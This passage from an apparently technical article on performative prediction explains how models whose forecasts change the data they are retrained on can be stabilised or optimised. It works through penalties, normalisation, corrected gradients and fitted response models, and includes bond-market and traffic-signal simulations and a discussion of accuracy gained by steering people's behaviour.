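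Hardt proves that normalised scores approach the right proportions for any positive b, unless they start exactly opposite to the correct scores. Each refit multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the current and correct scores by at most b/(α + b), where α is the size of the part of the outcomes that the model does not influence. In the example, α is 1, so this bound is 0.9. However, the published scores no longer predict watch times. The method also fails when feedback is strongly self-negating. With b = −9, the order of the two clips reverses at every refit.

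Both methods assume that part of each outcome, which Hardt calls the stable signal, does not depend on the model. The records in the policing model with two identical regions contain no such signal, because recorded crime follows the patrols. A penalty would shrink the forecasts to zero, and normalisation would repeat the starting split for ever.

### The missing part of the gradient

A penalty can stabilise retraining, but it doesn't generally lead to the optimal point. To find that point, an operator has to know how the loss changes when the model changes the data. Ordinary training leaves this out, because it calculates the slope of the loss with the data held fixed. The full slope has a second term:

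full slope = slope with the data fixed + slope from the change in the data

On the road where the optimal forecast is 20.93 minutes, the fixed-data slope is zero at 20 minutes, so ordinary retraining stops there. The second term at that point is −6, because the variance falls by 6 for each extra minute of forecast. At 20.93 minutes the two terms are +3.3 and −3.3, so they cancel.

If the noise has a fixed size, the corrected gradient is (1 − b) times the ordinary one. When b is above 1, this factor is negative, so the corrected gradient points towards the stable point while the ordinary one points away.

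Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, estimate the second term from past deployments. They assume that the data follow a known type of distribution, such as a normal distribution whose mean depends on the model. Each round has three steps:

1. Deploy the model and estimate the mean of the data it produces.
2. Compare this mean and the model's parameters with those from earlier deployments, to estimate how far the mean moves when each parameter changes.
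3. Calculate the second term from this estimate, add it to the ordinary gradient and take a step.

The comparison needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so it can't be used for large models. As in Gao and colleagues' method, the change from one model to the next must be neither too small nor too large.

Suppose demand for a good is 100 − 10p at price p. Ordinary gradient steps treat demand as fixed and keep raising the price until it reaches 10, where nobody buys. The corrected gradient stops at 5, where revenue is highest. In a simulation with five goods, full refits kept every price at the permitted maximum, while the corrected method found the best prices. Its loss was also about 9% lower than that of ordinary gradient steps in a simulated spam filter, and less than a tenth as large in a regression problem. These tests favour the method because the simulated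 data had the distributions it assumed.

*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) extends the approach to slow responses. Its method uses recent deployments to estimate how the next round of data depends on both the model and the current data, then calculates the long-run effect.

### When the full loss has one valley

Gradient steps reliably find the optimal point only if the full loss has no other local minima. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a loss that is convex on fixed data does not guarantee this. Under an extra condition on how the data respond, the full loss is guaranteed to be convex when the ratio ρ is at most one half, which is half the limit for retraining to settle. For some responses that only shift or stretch the data, the full loss can be convex however strong the feedback is.

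When b is between one half and one, retraining can settle on the worst model available. Suppose the coin from earlier has no bias of its own and b is 0.6. Retraining leads to a forecast of 50%, heads comes up 50% of the time, and the expected squared error is 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower error. For example, a forecast of 100% makes heads come up 80% of the time, with an error of 0.20.

Miller and colleagues also propose a two-stage method that first fits a model of how the data depend on the forecast, then finds the forecast that would do best if that model were correct. In the road example, the operator would deliberately vary the forecasts to estimate a, b and the forecast's effect on the variance, then calculate the best forecast directly.

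*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) analyses what happens when the response model is wrong. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's summary, the extra loss combines an error from the wrong model, which more data cannot remove, with a statistical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. A general search without a response model avoids the first error, but its statistical error shrinks much more slowly. With five parameters, halving the statistical error takes four times as much data with the response model and about 64 times as much without it.

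The general search that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe can still rule out some models without deploying them. After each deployment, the operator calculates every other model's loss on the same data. A model's true loss differs from this calculated loss by at most a constant times its distance from the deployed model, so the operator can discard models whose calculated loss is high enough.

*Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) combines the two approaches. The loss function is usually known even if the response is not, so the method calculates the ordinary part of the slope from current data and estimates the rest by deploying nearby models. It doesn't require a formula for the response, but it can stop at a point where the slope is zero even if another model would have a lower loss.

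### Four ways to retrain a simulated dealer

Nagarajan and Ashok compared ordinary retraining with three corrected versions in their bond market, with a multiplier of size 1.21. Their correction accounts for the informed trade that the dealer loses by quoting a wider spread. Each unit of that trade earns the dealer the half-spread, h, and costs the dealer ψ when the price moves. The correction is therefore proportional to −ε(h − ψ), where ε is the trade lost per unit of extra half-spread. It widens the spread when h is below ψ and narrows it when h is above ψ.

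| Method | Final half-spread | Result after ten deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 0.16 | Collapsed to a very narrow spread |
| Correction from the formula | 0.36 | Did not settle |
| Correction from a flexible neural network | 0.66 | Did not settle |
| Correction from curves of a known shape | 3.19 | Converged |

The flexible network predicted trades from the dealer's quotes, and the researchers used its slope to estimate the response. The network had enough capacity to fit the data, but the deployed spreads covered so narrow a range that curves with very different slopes could fit the trades there. Its estimated slope started at −0.84, compared with −1.79 from the formula, then changed sign and stayed near zero, so the correction disappeared or pointed the wrong way. The formula-based version failed too, because it still took the ordinary part of its gradient from the network.

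The version that converged fitted only six numbers. It assumed that both ordinary and informed trade decline exponentially as the spread widens, and measured the decline by making small random changes to the quotes. Its steps shrank from 0.35 to 0.02, and it ended within 0.7% of its own estimate of the best spread.

The correction needed safeguards as well as the fitted curves to succeed. An exponential curve is almost straight over a narrow range, so early fits extrapolated badly, and without limits the spread reached its cap. Nagarajan and Ashok therefore limited each step to 35% and stopped the correction whenever the data could not determine the curves.

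The best spread is also uncertain. The formula put it at 1.64, about half the final value, because it leaves out changes in liquidity and a limit on informed trade. The researchers instead checked the result against new deployments at controlled spreads, but they analysed these with curves of the same assumed shape. The comparison shows that a structured correction can work where ordinary retraining fails, but one random seed and ten deployments are too few to show how often it will.

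### Retiming signals as drivers adapt

Traffic engineers face the same loop when they retime signals, because better timings change both the routes drivers take and the number of people who drive. In *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 days of traffic in downtown Denver, controlling the signals at 28 junctions. Each day, their method estimates demand, tries 50 slightly different timing plans in an offline simulator, and adjusts the plan in use slightly in the direction that improves traffic.

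The offline simulator lets drivers change routes but holds the number of trips fixed. The gradient therefore includes drivers' quick response but, by design, omits the slower change in demand, which the controller can't predict. The method is meant to find a stable point, where the timings suit the demand they produce, rather than the optimal one.

On day 60, 16 of the 28 junctions had the best grade for delay, 11 had the second-best and one had a lower grade. A general optimiser did worse when the researchers reran it every 15 days than when they ran it once. Keeping the timings fixed did not remove the fluctuations either, because travellers kept reacting to their own recent journeys.

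The gradual method's advantage over simpler methods varied with traffic. When the researchers tested the day-50 plans on the original demand, the average wait per trip was 218.8 seconds with the gradual method, 219.3 with a standard timing formula that was only partly updated each day, and 248.7 with the default plan. The advantage was larger with half the traffic that the gradual method had on day 50, when the average wait was 184.4 seconds, compared with 195.6 for the best alternative. The gradual method also worked about as well when the offline simulator had the wrong route choices and noisy demand. All the travellers followed behavioural formulas chosen by the researchers, so a field trial could give different results.

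### Accuracy gained by making people predictable

The main objection to training for the optimal point is that a model can become more accurate by changing people instead of learning about them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's loss into its loss on the existing data and the change in that loss when deployment alters the data. They call improvement in the first part learning and in the second steering. For the fair coin with b = 0.6, replacing a forecast of 50% with one of 100% raises the loss on existing data from 0.25 to 0.50. Deployment then lowers the loss by 0.30, to 0.20, so the whole gain comes from steering.

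*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) analyses this problem for yes-or-no outcomes. If the outcome has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecast's error, and the second is the unpredictability of the outcome itself, which is greatest when p is 50%. The paper shows that minimising the sum can favour a forecast that is more biased or that pushes p towards an extreme, because the second term falls by more than the first rises.

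If the response is a straight line and b is below one half, the optimal forecast moves the outcome further from 50% than the stable forecast does, by a factor of 1 + b²/(1 − 2b), as long as neither the forecast nor the outcome reaches 0 or 100%. Squared error does not measure whether this shift is harmful, which depends on which outcome is more common. In the hospital example with b = −0.6, the stable score and the admission rate are both 25%. The optimal score is 31.8%, which prompts more care and reduces admissions to 20.9%. But if heads on the biased coin stands for a loan default, the optimal forecast raises the default rate from 75% to 90% at b = 0.6.

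Training for the optimal point can also reduce the model's influence on the outcome. With b = −0.8, the biased coin comes up heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%. The rate is 55.6% at the stable point and 56.9% at the optimal one, so the optimal model moves the rate less from 60%.

One reply is that an operator can require forecasts to match the outcomes they cause. Perdomo proves that forecasts that do so on average, both overall and within many chosen groups, can always be found efficiently if outcomes are bounded and the operator may randomise. This holds even when the response to a forecast changes abruptly. In the example where staff intervene at ½, a forecast drawn at random from just above or just below ½ is right on average, because harm then occurs half the time. However, forecasts that meet this requirement can be useless, as the fair coin example shows.

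Perdomo therefore argues that the loss should include the wider goals of prediction. This makes the choice of goals explicit but doesn't determine which goals to choose. If the hospital minimised admissions alone, it would choose a score of 67%, at which the straight line gives zero admissions. The score would be false, and the hospital might not have enough staff to provide the care.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner offer a different reply, based on how much a firm can change people's behaviour, which they call its performative power. They show that this power limits how much the firm can gain by steering. In a simple model, competition between two firms with interchangeable services reduces it to zero. Steering is therefore mainly a concern with dominant platforms, though several small firms together can still have a large influence on one outcome.

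### Comparing the remedies

If b is below 1 and the operator only wants a forecast that comes true, partial updates are usually simpler than these corrections. The corrections are worthwhile when b is above 1 or when the stable model is much worse than the optimal one.

| Remedy | What the operator must know | Bias | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large forecasts | An upper limit on the size of b, or b itself to correct the bias | The outcome is 1 + d times the forecast | Rankings mislead if b differs between items. |
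| Normalisation | That b is positive and similar for all items | Discards the scale | Rankings can reverse at every refit if b is strongly negative. |
| Gradient corrected from past deployments | The type of data distribution | Forecasts may differ from average outcomes on purpose | Noise hides the response when deployments barely differ. |
| Fitted response model | The shape of the response | The same, plus any error in the assumed shape | The model extrapolates badly beyond the forecasts already tried. |
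| Trials of nearby models | That the full loss changes smoothly | The same as for the corrected gradient | It needs extra deployments and may stop at a local solution. |
| Small steps with a simulator | The fast part of the response | Ignores the slow part | Demand may change enough to cancel the improvement. |
| Honest randomised forecasts | Only the range of possible outcomes | None on average | The forecasts may explain nothing, and identical cases can get different ones. |
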